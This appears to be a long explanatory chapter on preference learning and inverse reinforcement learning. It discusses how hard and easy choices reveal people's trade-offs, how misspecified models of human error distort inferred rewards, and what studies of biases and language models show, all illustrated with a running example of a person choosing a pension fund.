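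The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. People care about far more than they get a chance to show. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run from one. He is also confident that the French president's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same, because a scorpion threatens health and most people value health.

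His solution is to infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. People want many things only for their consequences, so the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the value of any change it makes to the chances of other outcomes. If catching flu is worth −100 to Miriam and a vaccination cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, the vaccination is worth 15 to her. A learner that had inferred this reason would stop recommending injections once she was immune, but one that used only her behaviour might infer that she likes being vaccinated and keep recommending them.

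By the same reasoning, the learner could infer from Ruth's dislike of yearly charges that she would also dislike an exit fee, which she has never come across, since both leave her with less money. But the learner needs to know what she believes. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what it should do for someone who smokes and wrongly believes that smoking is harmless. His method also works best for things nearly everyone agrees about, such as scorpions and catastrophes. A learner can't use it to work out how much of her pension Ruth would give up to avoid investing in arms manufacturers if she values both for their own sake.

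### Why uncertain decisions reveal trade-offs

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell study people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. They prove that a learner can discover how these people weigh one kind of error against the other only if some of the decisions are uncertain. This result conflicts with the premise that hard choices carry no usable evidence.

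Laidlaw and Russell's main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat each patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one carries a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is carries a loss of 1 − c. Four outcomes are possible, each with its own loss, but they show that the decision depends on these losses only through c. If a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, c is 0.1.

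Let q be the probability that a patient is having a heart attack, given the records and test results. Treatment has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c, and no treatment has an expected cost of q × (1 − c). Treatment is at least as good when

(1 − q) × c ≤ q × (1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c

An ideal doctor therefore treats every patient whose chance of a heart attack is at least c, and the learner looks for the point where the doctor's decisions switch. If the doctor treats a patient with an 11% chance and sends home one with a 9% chance, c is between 0.09 and 0.11.

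If the tests were perfect, q would always be 0 or 1, and all ideal doctors would act identically, whatever their c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then estimate c reliably. For any method and any margin of error below 0.25, there is some value of c for which the estimate is off by at least that margin half the time or more, however many patients are in the data.

With uncertain cases, the learner needs at least one patient just above the threshold and one just below it. Let ε be the margin of error it will accept, and let p × ε be the smallest share of patients who fall within ε of the threshold on either side. The chance that m patients all miss one particular side is at most exp(−p × ε × m), and there are two sides. To keep the total chance of failure below δ, it is enough to have

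m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

If patients are spread evenly over all probabilities, p is 1, and the learner needs about 185 decisions to find c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If a tenth as many patients are close to the threshold, it needs over 1,800. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

The most informative patients are thus the ones over whom the doctor is most torn. In the earlier calculation, one choice across a wide gap was as informative as 76 across a narrow one because the learner only had to determine which option Ruth preferred. Here the learner already assumes that the doctor prefers right decisions to wrong ones, and it has to estimate a rate of exchange. Close choices are also better for measuring amounts under the Boltzmann formula. The information a choice carries about the exact gap in value is proportional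 to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of picking the better option. With b = 1, this is 0.25 when two options are equally good and 0.018 when they are 4 apart, about a 14-fold difference.

#### What the theorem assumes about the doctor

The basic theorem assumes a doctor who never errs, even when the two options are almost equally good, which is where mistakes are expected under the easy-choice assumption. The learner must also know each patient's true probability, and the doctor's own estimate must match it. A doctor with a c of 0.1 who believes every risk is twice its true size will treat patients whose true risk is only 5%. The learner will infer that this doctor considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, when the doctor actually considers it nine times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not minimise expected costs as the theorem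 requires.

They do allow for one kind of imperfect doctor, who uses the best rule from a limited set. A rushed doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows this, it can calculate each patient's probability from those two measurements alone. The doctor's decisions again switch when that probability crosses c, and the same formula gives the number of decisions the learner needs.

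If the learner doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, it has to work that out too. The number of decisions it needs then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the margin of error can require four times as many. The theorem also depends on a condition that rules out certain cases where a doctor using other information would make nearly the same decisions at this value of c but quite different ones at other values. When the doctor relies on only a few measurements, the number of decisions needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of measurements available.

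If the learner assumes only that the doctor's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible ones, which looks like a more natural model of imperfection, it cannot determine c exactly even from unlimited data. Knowing that someone is nearly rational isn't enough without knowing what form their errors take, just as knowing that Ruth gets some things right wasn't enough under Cherniak's condition.

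Laidlaw and Russell also let the trade-off vary between groups. A doctor might apply one threshold to insured patients and another to uninsured ones, and a learner can estimate each separately. This helps with unstable weights if the designer already suspects what the weights depend on.

### When a known bias helps

A learner that knows the form of someone's errors can sometimes learn more from them than from perfect behaviour. If Ruth read every page without effort, she would tick the cheapest fund whether she minded charges a little or a lot. Suppose instead that she reads down the list and stops at the first fund whose charges she can tolerate. If she passes over six funds that charge 1% or more and ticks the seventh, which charges 0.8%, her limit is at least 0.8% and below 1%. The learner can infer this only if it knows that she stops this way.

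*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested the idea with simulated people, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check a learner's answer. The simulated people had biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and the learner was told which bias each one had. In small, randomly generated worlds, every type of bias they tried, except a distorted response to gains and losses, made people easier to learn from at some strength than perfectly rational people were.

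Their driving simulation shows why. A driver has to merge into a lane, and the learner considers four possible reward functions, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars under all four. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also does this if speed matters little, but otherwise tries to overtake by leaving the road. The learner gains about half of the information it needs to identify the short-sighted driver's reward function, and almost none of what it needs to identify the other driver's.

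The benefit disappears if the learner assumes the wrong bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too many steps away for them to consider. The learner infers that the small reward must be nearly as good as the larger one. The learner often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength.

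Hard choices can be the best evidence a preference learner has, provided it has the right model of the errors people make. A learner with a bad enough model would do better to ignore hard choices, so ignoring them may be sensible when it doesn't know how people go wrong.

### Tests on language models

AI developers face a similar problem when they want a model to do work that people can't reliably check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two options. They can train the model on related tasks that are easier to check and trust that the skill carries over, or break the hard task into easier parts.

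Results from recent experiments differ on how well skills carry over. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports training models on 802 of the simpler problems in a collection. All but one of the training methods also improved performance on harder problems presented in the same way. It was more difficult to carry a skill over to problems presented differently.

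In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found more limited generalization. They ranked the questions in six test collections by how well thousands of language models had answered them, then divided each collection into ten levels of difficulty. Models trained on one level improved most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and some models ended up worse than before training. Hase and colleagues had earlier found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues suspect that such conflicts arise partly because researchers relied on human judgments of difficulty, which were mostly a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. If a designer selects choices that are easy for Ruth, they may not be easy for the learner.

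All these questions have right answers, so they test whether a skill carries over, which is different from whether a preference does.

#### Dropping difficult comparisons

Other researchers have asked what to do with difficult comparisons when training chatbots on preferences. They mostly use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

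- Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, took the pairs with the closest ratings, about a tenth of the data, and had the model simply imitate the preferred answers. On one benchmark this raised its win rate from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, and it also worked better than dropping those pairs. On another benchmark the same model did worse than with ordinary DPO.
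- Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept only the hardest tenth of the pairs and threw the rest away. Chatbots trained on these usually matched or beat ones trained on everything. Models trained to score answers did slightly worse than with the full data on three of four datasets.
- Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, threw away the harder half of one dataset. Their method raised win rates by 9 to 16 percentage points. Reversing the labels on the hardest pairs didn't help, so mislabelling probably wasn't the main cause of the trouble. Larger models could use a larger share of the hard pairs.

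Qi et al. and Gao et al. give nearly opposite advice, although both base their measures of difficulty on how far an already trained model scores the preferred answer above the other. The conflict may arise because they use different models for scoring, since a pair that is hard for a weak model may be easy for a strong one.

None of this tests the easy-choice assumption directly. A pair can be hard for a model and easy for a person, and AI systems supplied many of the preferences in these datasets. Pang and colleagues' method still suggests a use for close choices, because imitating the chosen answer does little harm if the other was only slightly better.

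#### Values and surface features

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a model can carry preferences over from simple choices to trade-offs. It showed language models a series of choices by one user, who might always pick an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The models then had to predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoids harm but writes informally or one that promotes justice but writes formally.

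Across nine models, the prediction followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing the models 40 earlier choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, and telling them to go by the underlying value raised it only to 33%. They did well when told which values the options represented, so much of the difficulty seems to be working out the value from the choices. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may do better.

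The user's earlier choices have the same weakness as Ruth's choice of a (3, 3) fund over a (2, 1) fund. The value and the writing style always point to the same option, so the choices fit someone who cares only about avoiding harm and someone who cares only about formal writing equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting by the value isn't always the reasonable answer. Without evidence either way, the models' predictions reflected their own assumptions about what people care about, which mostly favored style. One choice in which value and style conflicted would have been more useful than forty more in which they agreed.

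### When there may be no preference to find

All of these methods assume that Ruth has weights for a learner to discover. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed that people construct a preference when asked for one, rather than drawing on stored values. Hayden and Niv take up this view in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), pointing out that different ways of measuring what something is worth to a person give different answers. But Shubatt and Yang's work on valuations suggests that the difficulty of comparing options could cause these differences even in people with stable preferences.

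Hayden and Niv's argument also casts doubt on whether easy choices reveal values on a common scale. Someone who is very thirsty will take an orange over a car, and someone who needs to travel will take the car, without putting either on such a scale. De Font-Reaulx considers the evidence that brains compute values in a common currency overwhelming. Hayden and Niv's reply to such claims is that these brain signals might reflect attention or planned movements, which tend to correlate with value.

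Ruth's brain doesn't need to contain weights for a learner to model her with them, as long as she chooses as though it did. But some simple rules lead to choices that don't fit this model. She might compare charges first and look at arms manufacturers only if the charges scores are less than one point apart. She would then pick (3, 0) over (2, 3), which would require a to be more than three times b. She would also pick (2.5, 1.1) over (3, 1), which would require a to be less than a fifth of b. No fixed weights fit both choices, even though she would find both easy.

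#### Answers that change

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how stable people's answers are in a difficult moral choice. In at least three sessions each, spread over up to two weeks, 404 people decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of children, past drinking and the years of life they stood to gain. Six of the cases came up twice in every session.

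On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Someone tossing a coin the same number of times would have done so 34 to 38% of the time. Answers were most stable when all but one of the features favored the same patient. People who took longer gave slightly less stable answers, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. This counts against the idea that a learner should trust a decision more if the person thought about it for longer.

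The weights themselves seemed to change for some participants. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that the models agreed somewhat less the further apart the sessions were. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and weights were both unstable than for people whose answers and weights were both stable. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse over time.

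Other participants came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. They might have been getting tired, or they might have worked out what they believed. A learner should probably ignore the change if they were tired and follow it if they had thought the matter through, but their choices alone don't show which it was.

#### Choices that change the person

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, explains why behaviour doesn't reveal cases in which neither option is better but the two aren't equal. Someone torn in this way between tennis and football may commit to tennis and play it every week, just as someone who had always preferred it would, or drift between the two, just as someone indifferent would. A learner that mistakes commitment for an existing preference may recommend tennis when the person could still have committed to football. Villiger suggests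 programming AI systems to flag possible cases, for example when the options serve different kinds of value and the data fit several explanations equally well.

The philosopher L. A. Paul described a further kind of choice, which she called transformative. People who have never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming one may change what they value. None of their earlier choices, however easy, involved the experience they now have to judge. A learner could ask parents, but Villiger doubts that this solves the problem. One parent's 8 out of 10 may not mean the same as another's, and their scales seem to share no two fixed points that a learner could use to convert between them.

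Ruth's pension is a milder case. She has never been retired, and at seventy she may want things she can't imagine now. But most of them will probably cost money, so her easy choice of lower charges is a good guide to choosing among the forty funds even if her other preferences change.

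## Error models and priors in reward inference

A learner that uses hard choices, or that measures anything from easy ones, needs a model of human error in the planner's place. Any model simple enough to write down will be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers can detect differences between data from real people and data generated with the standard models. They expect some misspecification to remain, except possibly in very narrow domains. A designer therefore needs to know whether a slightly wrong model of a person leads to slightly wrong or badly wrong conclusions about what that person wants.

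### When small errors in the model stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied learners that pick whichever reward function makes the observed behaviour most probable. They measure how wrong a model is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

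P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) is the model's probability for that action. D is zero if P(a) = Q(a) for every action a.

Their first theorem covers actions on a continuous scale, such as the positions of a slider. For any model and any set of observations, some possible person differs from the model by as small a D as we like, yet the learner's estimate of that person's reward parameters has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

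In one example, a person chooses a slider setting from 0 to 1, and a parameter θ between 0 and 1 describes whether they like low or high settings. The learner sees a single choice, at 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but the person enormously overrates a tiny range of settings around 1. Because the range is so narrow, this quirk hardly affects their overall behaviour, and they would almost never choose a setting inside it. A learner would have to be extremely unlucky to see such a choice.

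Their second theorem gives a guarantee, under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. The guarantee is then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

where c measures how sharply the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the parameters change, and D is averaged over the situations the person meets. Hong and colleagues assume that the condition holds for both the person and the model. With unlimited data, the argument works even if only the model satisfies it, so a designer can check the condition without knowing how people decide.

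For a choice between two options under the Boltzmann formula with b = 1, c is the smallest value of P × (1 − P) over the gaps the learner considers possible. The value of 2/c is about 10 if the gap is at most 1 and about 113 if it can be as large as 4, so the guarantee is weakest for easy choices.

Two versions of Ruth's lunch show the difference:

- Soup is better by 2, and she orders it 80% of the time, when the formula predicts 88%. D is 0.027, and the learner infers a gap of 1.4.
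- One dish is better by 10, and she still picks the other 2% of the time by mistake. D is 0.10, and the learner infers a gap of 3.9.

The model's error is about four times as large in the second case, but the squared error in the gap is about a hundred times as large. The learner ranks the dishes correctly in both cases. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can therefore safely infer from easy choices which option Ruth prefers, but it estimates poorly how much she prefers it.

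The condition can fail in ordinary planning problems. Hong and colleagues describe a walker at the centre of a small grid, for whom going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing the walker go up doesn't show whether θ is near 1 or near 9, and a small error in the learner's model could switch its estimate from one to the other.

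In simulations of more natural errors, the inferred reward became gradually less accurate as the simulated person's bias grew. The simulated people moved through grids of 8 by 4 squares, where a goal was worth 3 and a nearer stopping place was worth 1, and they moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards.

The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A program trained to imitate them produced samples of 10,000 observations, from which the learner had to infer the pad's position. The learner's error fell as the researchers blended more of the players' behaviour into its model.

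These results are encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had only one unknown number to find, and blending in the players' own behaviour is a milder error than leaving out a bias altogether. The paper's theoretical bounds are also too loose to explain such good results. For example, take a case with five possible moves and rewards of up to 3, where the person discounts the future by a factor of 0.97 per step and the model assumes 0.98. The bound then allows D to be as large as 500, and at that value the model would assign almost no probability to the person's usual moves.

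### Which mismatches noisy rationality tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors a learner can make about how people behave and still infer the right reward function from unlimited data. A reward function is right by their looser standard if it has the same best policies as the true one, and by their stricter standard if it ranks all policies in the same order.

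Noisy rationality does well by the looser standard. It correctly identifies the best policies for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often, whatever the pattern of their errors. It fails for anyone else. Ruth meets this condition at lunch, but not on the pension form if she would usually tick the familiar name.

The result is less useful than it seems, because a learner with that much data could find the same best actions by counting what Ruth does most often in each situation. The learner infers a reward function so that it can advise her in new circumstances, but Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee correct advice once the consequences of actions change.

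By the stricter standard, a learner that assumes noisy rationality can be wrong only about the value of b, and only if b is the same in every situation. Suppose the better of two dishes is worth 2 more to Ruth, and the better of two funds is worth 3 more. At lunch her b is 1, but the fund documents are so confusing that her b for funds is 0.2, so she picks the better fund only 65% of the time. A learner that assumes b = 1 throughout infers a gap of 2 for lunch and 0.6 for the funds. It ranks the dishes and the funds correctly, but if it has time to help with only one decision, it will choose lunch, even though the choice of fund matters more to Ruth.

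Assuming perfect rationality is worse still, since it tolerates no mismatch at all by either standard.

#### A nearly correct discount factor

All the standard models also fail if the learner is wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct value might not give nearly correct results, although they had supposed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two reward functions are almost unrelated.

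Potential shaping explains why a small error in the discount factor can matter a lot. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't tell Ruth's reward function from a version that subtracts 900 for walking to a café and adds 1,000 one step later, when she is there, because the two changes cancel exactly. But if Ruth's own discount factor is 0.91, the 1,000 is worth 910 to her when she sets out, so the altered version gives her 10 extra for every walk to the café. If nothing else in her day is worth as much as 10, the altered version implies that she should go there constantly. With larger cancelling amounts, even a tiny error in the discount factor would matter this much.

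#### Two ways to measure a wrong answer

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of behaviour is safe against small changes in what the person does. Any such change, however small, might lead the learner to infer nearly the opposite ranking. This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues' second theorem, mostly because the two groups measure error differently.

Suppose Ruth chooses soup over salad 50.1% of the time, but a tiny flaw in the model makes the learner treat this as 49.9%. The learner then ranks salad above soup. Skalse and Abate count this as the worst possible error because the order has reversed, while Hong and colleagues count it as almost no error because the inferred gap between the dishes' values has moved only from 0.004 to −0.004. Hong and colleagues are right for somebody ordering Ruth's lunch, since she barely cares which dish she gets. But Skalse and Abate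 can fairly object that Hong and colleagues' measure would count doubling every value as a large error, even though doubling leaves Ruth's preferences unchanged.

### What the prior on rewards can exclude

The café example needed rewards of −900 and 1,000, when nothing else in the person's life was worth as much as 10. A learner can exclude such reward functions before it sees any behaviour by giving them a low prior probability. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one is still allowed.

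Some methods include a prior like this without stating it. One of the earliest methods of inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that makes the observed policy beat every alternative by as wide a margin as possible. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed in 2007 that this reward function is the most probable one under a prior under which most rewards are likely to be zero and large ones are exponentially unlikely. Such a prior would rule out the altered café rewards.

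In an extreme case that fits few people's preferences, the learner assumes that only one step in the environment carries any reward. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best, so a wrong value does no harm.

A more common restriction is to assume that value depends on a short list of features, such as a fund's charges and whether it invests in arms manufacturers. If the designer leaves something Ruth cares about off the list, the learner will attribute its effects on her choices to noise or to a listed feature that tends to accompany it.

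A prior on rewards alone can't replace a model of error, because a prior that treats gains and losses alike gives a reward function and its negative the same probability.

### Writing a known bias into the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe Alice, who sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café. On the way she passes a doughnut shop and goes in, although an identical shop was slightly closer to where she started. She would have gone to the closer shop if she had wanted a doughnut all along, and kept walking if she had wanted the café.

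Hyperbolic discounting can explain both parts of her walk. In this model, a reward d minutes away is worth its full value divided by 1 + k × d, where k sets how much delay reduces the value. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut has a full value of 5 and a meal at the café has a full value of 10.

| | Closer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on the route | Vegetarian café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes away when Alice sets off | 3 | 4 | 6 |
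| Value to her then | 1.25 | 1 | 1.43 |
| Minutes away when she reaches the shop on the route | – | 0 | 2 |
| Value to her then | – | 5 | 3.33 |

She sets off for the café because it has the highest value at that point, and she doesn't foresee that the doughnut will look better once she is at the door. A learner given k and the distances can infer that the café is worth between 1.75 and 3 times as much to her as a doughnut. She would have gone straight to the closer shop if the ratio were lower, and would have resisted the doughnut if it were higher.

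A learner that assumes noisy rationality cannot explain this walk well. It can only infer that Alice's behaviour is very noisy, so it learns little about what she wants.

The two models can also disagree about which she prefers. Suppose instead that she makes three trips, two for doughnuts and one to the café. A noisily rational learner with b = 1 compares two hypotheses, that the café is better by 1 and that doughnuts are better by 1. The extra doughnut trip multiplies the odds for doughnuts by e, so the learner favors doughnuts by about 2.7 to 1.

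Evans and colleagues inferred the person's preferences with a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, including by people who foresee temptation and take a longer route to avoid it. The person had taken such a route to the café. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Without hyperbolic discounting, the inference was that the person preferred doughnuts and that the café trip was noise.

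When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54% of them also thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as support for their model, but a 27 to 23 split could be due to chance. The result does suggest that people don't simply assume someone prefers whatever they choose most often.

The model also includes the normative assumption that Alice's real preference is the one without discounting, which makes eating the doughnut a lapse. Someone else might say that she really does want doughnuts more when she is standing beside them, as Ruth might want cake more when it is at the front of the counter. We can't decide between these views from Alice's walk or from how well the model fits it.

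A designer who allows for many biases will find that several fit the same behavior, which makes the data less decisive. When Evans and colleagues told people nothing about what Alice knew, more of them attributed her walk to a false belief, such as not knowing that the closer shop was open, or to a preference for one shop, than to temptation.

A bias can still help the learner if the designer knows about it, as it did with the short-sighted driver. In another example from Chan and colleagues, two rewards of unknown size lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away regardless of the rewards, but an optimist heads for the larger one, so a learner that accounts for the optimism can infer which reward is larger.

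### Learning the errors from data

A designer can try to have the learner infer people's biases instead of writing down each one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner, using simulated people with various biases in small grid worlds.

Mindermann and Armstrong had proved that a person's rewards and planning errors can't both be inferred from behavior without further assumptions. Shah et al. therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across many tasks. They also needed either to give the learner the true rewards in some of the tasks, so that it could work out the person's errors there and apply them elsewhere, or to have it start by assuming the person was close to optimal and adjust from there.

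Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network only approximated planning, and this approximation reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need a compromise between flexible learning and built-in knowledge of how people err.

For Ruth, tasks with known rewards could resemble experiments in which researchers pay people for correct answers. A learner could watch how she errs when she is paid to find the cheapest fund and assume that she errs the same way when choosing her own pension. This assumption is reasonable if the same thing makes both tasks hard. It fails if she treats them differently, as people did when they mistook riskless tasks for gambles.

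### Noise that depends on difficulty

A learner can keep the Boltzmann formula and lower b as decisions get harder, instead of discarding hard choices. Horter and colleagues lower b for judgments that look biased. A learner could also lower b based on any observable measure of difficulty, such as Enke and Shubatt's complexity index.

In their two problems with a gap of about $7, 91% of people took the sure payment when the lottery was simple and 58% when it was complicated. If people cared only about average payouts, b was 0.34 per dollar in the simple problem and 0.046 in the complicated one. If a learner knows these values and the size of the gap, and is inferring which option someone prefers, one choice multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen option by 10 in the simple problem and by 1.4 in the complicated one. About seven choices of the same option in the complicated problem would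 provide as much evidence as one choice in the simple problem.

The easy-choice assumption can be seen as the limiting case in which b is zero for every hard decision. If b is above zero, the learner can still learn about trade-offs from hard choices. The learner also avoids the mistake in Ruth's case, where holding b constant across her choices of lunch and funds made the pension look less important than it was.

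However, doubling b has the same effect on choices as doubling the gap, so the learner can't estimate a separate b for each decision from the same choices it uses to measure the gap. It has to get the values of b elsewhere, usually from tasks with known answers.

Lowering b also doesn't correct for errors that people share. Suppose 1,000 people choose between two funds on a confusing form, and 600 of them pick the worse one because they recognise its name. Even if each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen fund by only 1.4, the 200 extra wrong choices give odds of more than 10²⁹ to 1 in favour of the worse fund. A low b protects a learner only while it has little data, so with more data the learner must also allow for errors that repeat.

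### Best use of limited thinking

Another approach is to model where the errors come from. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2024) treats people as following a sensible procedure but stopping early. The learner infers both a person's goal and their budget, the number of steps they complete before acting. Standard models instead start from the best decision and add the same amount of noise everywhere.

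Jacob and colleagues tested their model by inferring where people were heading from their routes and what speakers meant from what they said, and by predicting moves in human chess games. It did as well as or better than Boltzmann models on all three tasks. The budgets it inferred correlated with players' skill and with the difficulty of the task.

Suppose Ruth reads only the first ten funds in a list of forty and ticks the cheapest of those ten, although twelve cheaper ones come later. A learner that assumes she read the whole list will treat her choice as evidence that she doesn't much mind charges, while one that accounts for her stopping after ten will treat it as evidence that she does. If she had picked at random from the ten, she would have had a one in ten chance of ticking the cheapest, so the odds that she cares about charges may rise as much as tenfold.

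The learner must still know the procedure Ruth follows, including the order in which she considers the funds. In the original story, she ticked a name she recognised. If the model assumes she compares charges, no budget can explain that choice. A small budget can also be hard to distinguish from a lack of interest in charges, because someone who doesn't care about them has little reason to read on.

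### Beliefs, and what the noise stands for

Economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices often make a different strong assumption, called rational expectations. Under this assumption, people's beliefs about the outcomes of their actions match the real probabilities. This is convenient because researchers can estimate those probabilities from data without asking people what they believed.

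Rawat and Rust point out that newer "model-free" methods still assume people expected what in fact tended to happen, even when the methods seem to assume nothing about expectations. These methods learn directly from records of what people did and what happened next, without estimating the probability of each outcome. If Ruth ticked the familiar fund because she wrongly thought it would earn more than the others, such a method will infer that she likes the name or doesn't mind the charges.

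Models built on this assumption have had some success. Rawat and Rust cite work by Todd and Wolpin in which a model fitted only to a control group accurately predicted how people's behaviour changed in a field experiment. They also describe evidence against the assumption from a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. Because players serve to win the game, the researchers could fix the reward in advance and infer the players' beliefs instead. They argue that the players served suboptimally because they misjudged how their choices affected their chances of winning.

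That method could also help a preference learner. If the learner first watches Ruth in a setting where her goal is obvious, it may learn how her beliefs are mistaken and correct for those mistakes in other settings. Rawat and Rust note that researchers have done relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are only partly rational.

Economists also interpret the noise in the Boltzmann formula differently from most AI researchers. In their version, Ruth always chooses what is best for her, but what she wants varies from day to day for reasons an observer can't see. If she orders salad on 12% of days, she wants salad on those days. If the noise stands for errors instead, she wants soup every day and orders salad by mistake 12% of the time.

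Both versions predict the same lunches, but they imply different advice. Suppose soup is worth 5 on average, salad is worth 3 and b = 1. On the error version, Ruth gets 4.76 on average when she chooses for herself, so an assistant could help her by ordering soup every day, which would give her 5. On the economists' version, she gets 5.13 on average when she chooses, because she takes salad only when it is better, so an assistant that always ordered soup would make her worse off. Many applications can use the formula without deciding between these versions, but an assistant that might overrule someone's choice has to decide.

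### Evidence from what people say

*What are biases anyway* distinguishes revealed preferences from stated preferences. An observer infers revealed preferences from a person's actions by assuming that the person is fully rational. Stated preferences can be learned by asking the person, but this requires assuming that what people say they prefer is accurate. The paper adds a third possibility, that preferences are internal mental judgments.

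Armstrong has explored normative assumptions based on speech, such as that people's stated values are accurate, or that a choice they say they regret was a mistake. Such assumptions can distinguish between accounts that fit the rest of someone's behaviour equally well. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that uses only the smoking can predict it very well and still be wrong about what this person values, and the most obvious clue to those values is an expression of regret.

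Taken literally, both assumptions are false. People regret good decisions that turned out badly, such as not taking an umbrella when the forecast gave a 5% chance of rain. They may express regret to be polite or because others expect it. They also tend to state the values they would like to have, so someone may sincerely say that health comes first but still buy crisps every afternoon.

Regret also depends on learning that another choice would have been better. Ruth will probably never learn what her pension would have been worth in the cheaper fund, so she may be content with a choice that cost her 40% of her money. Her silence is therefore weak evidence that she chose well.

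A learner can treat a statement as evidence with its own error rate. If people express regret after 60% of the mistakes they discover and after 20% of good choices with bad results, an expression of regret triples the odds that the choice was a mistake. Asking what someone regrets can help further. An investor who says "I didn't notice the charges" has identified a missing fact that anyone can check, while one who says "I wish I'd picked the other one" might only mean that the other fund did better.

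### How people interpret one another's choices

People seem to infer each other's preferences fairly well, so a designer might copy whatever model they use. Jern, Lucas and Kemp tested one possible model in their 2017 paper, *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. Participants ranked 47 choices that others had made by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Their rankings agreed with the model, which works backwards from choices to preferences, much as inverse reinforcement learning does.

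Such a model accounts for what the person gave up. If Ruth chooses a plate with only soup over a plate with salad, bread and cake, she probably likes soup very much. If she chooses a plate with all four over an empty one, we learn almost nothing about soup.

This shows how people reason about one another, but their model of others could still be wrong. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues looked for a similar error in language models. When asked to predict people's choices between gambles, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus gave predictions closer to always taking the higher average payout than to people's actual choices. But when the models inferred preferences from other people's choices, their answers correlated highly with human answers. The researchers attribute this to people also assuming that others are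 more rational than they are.

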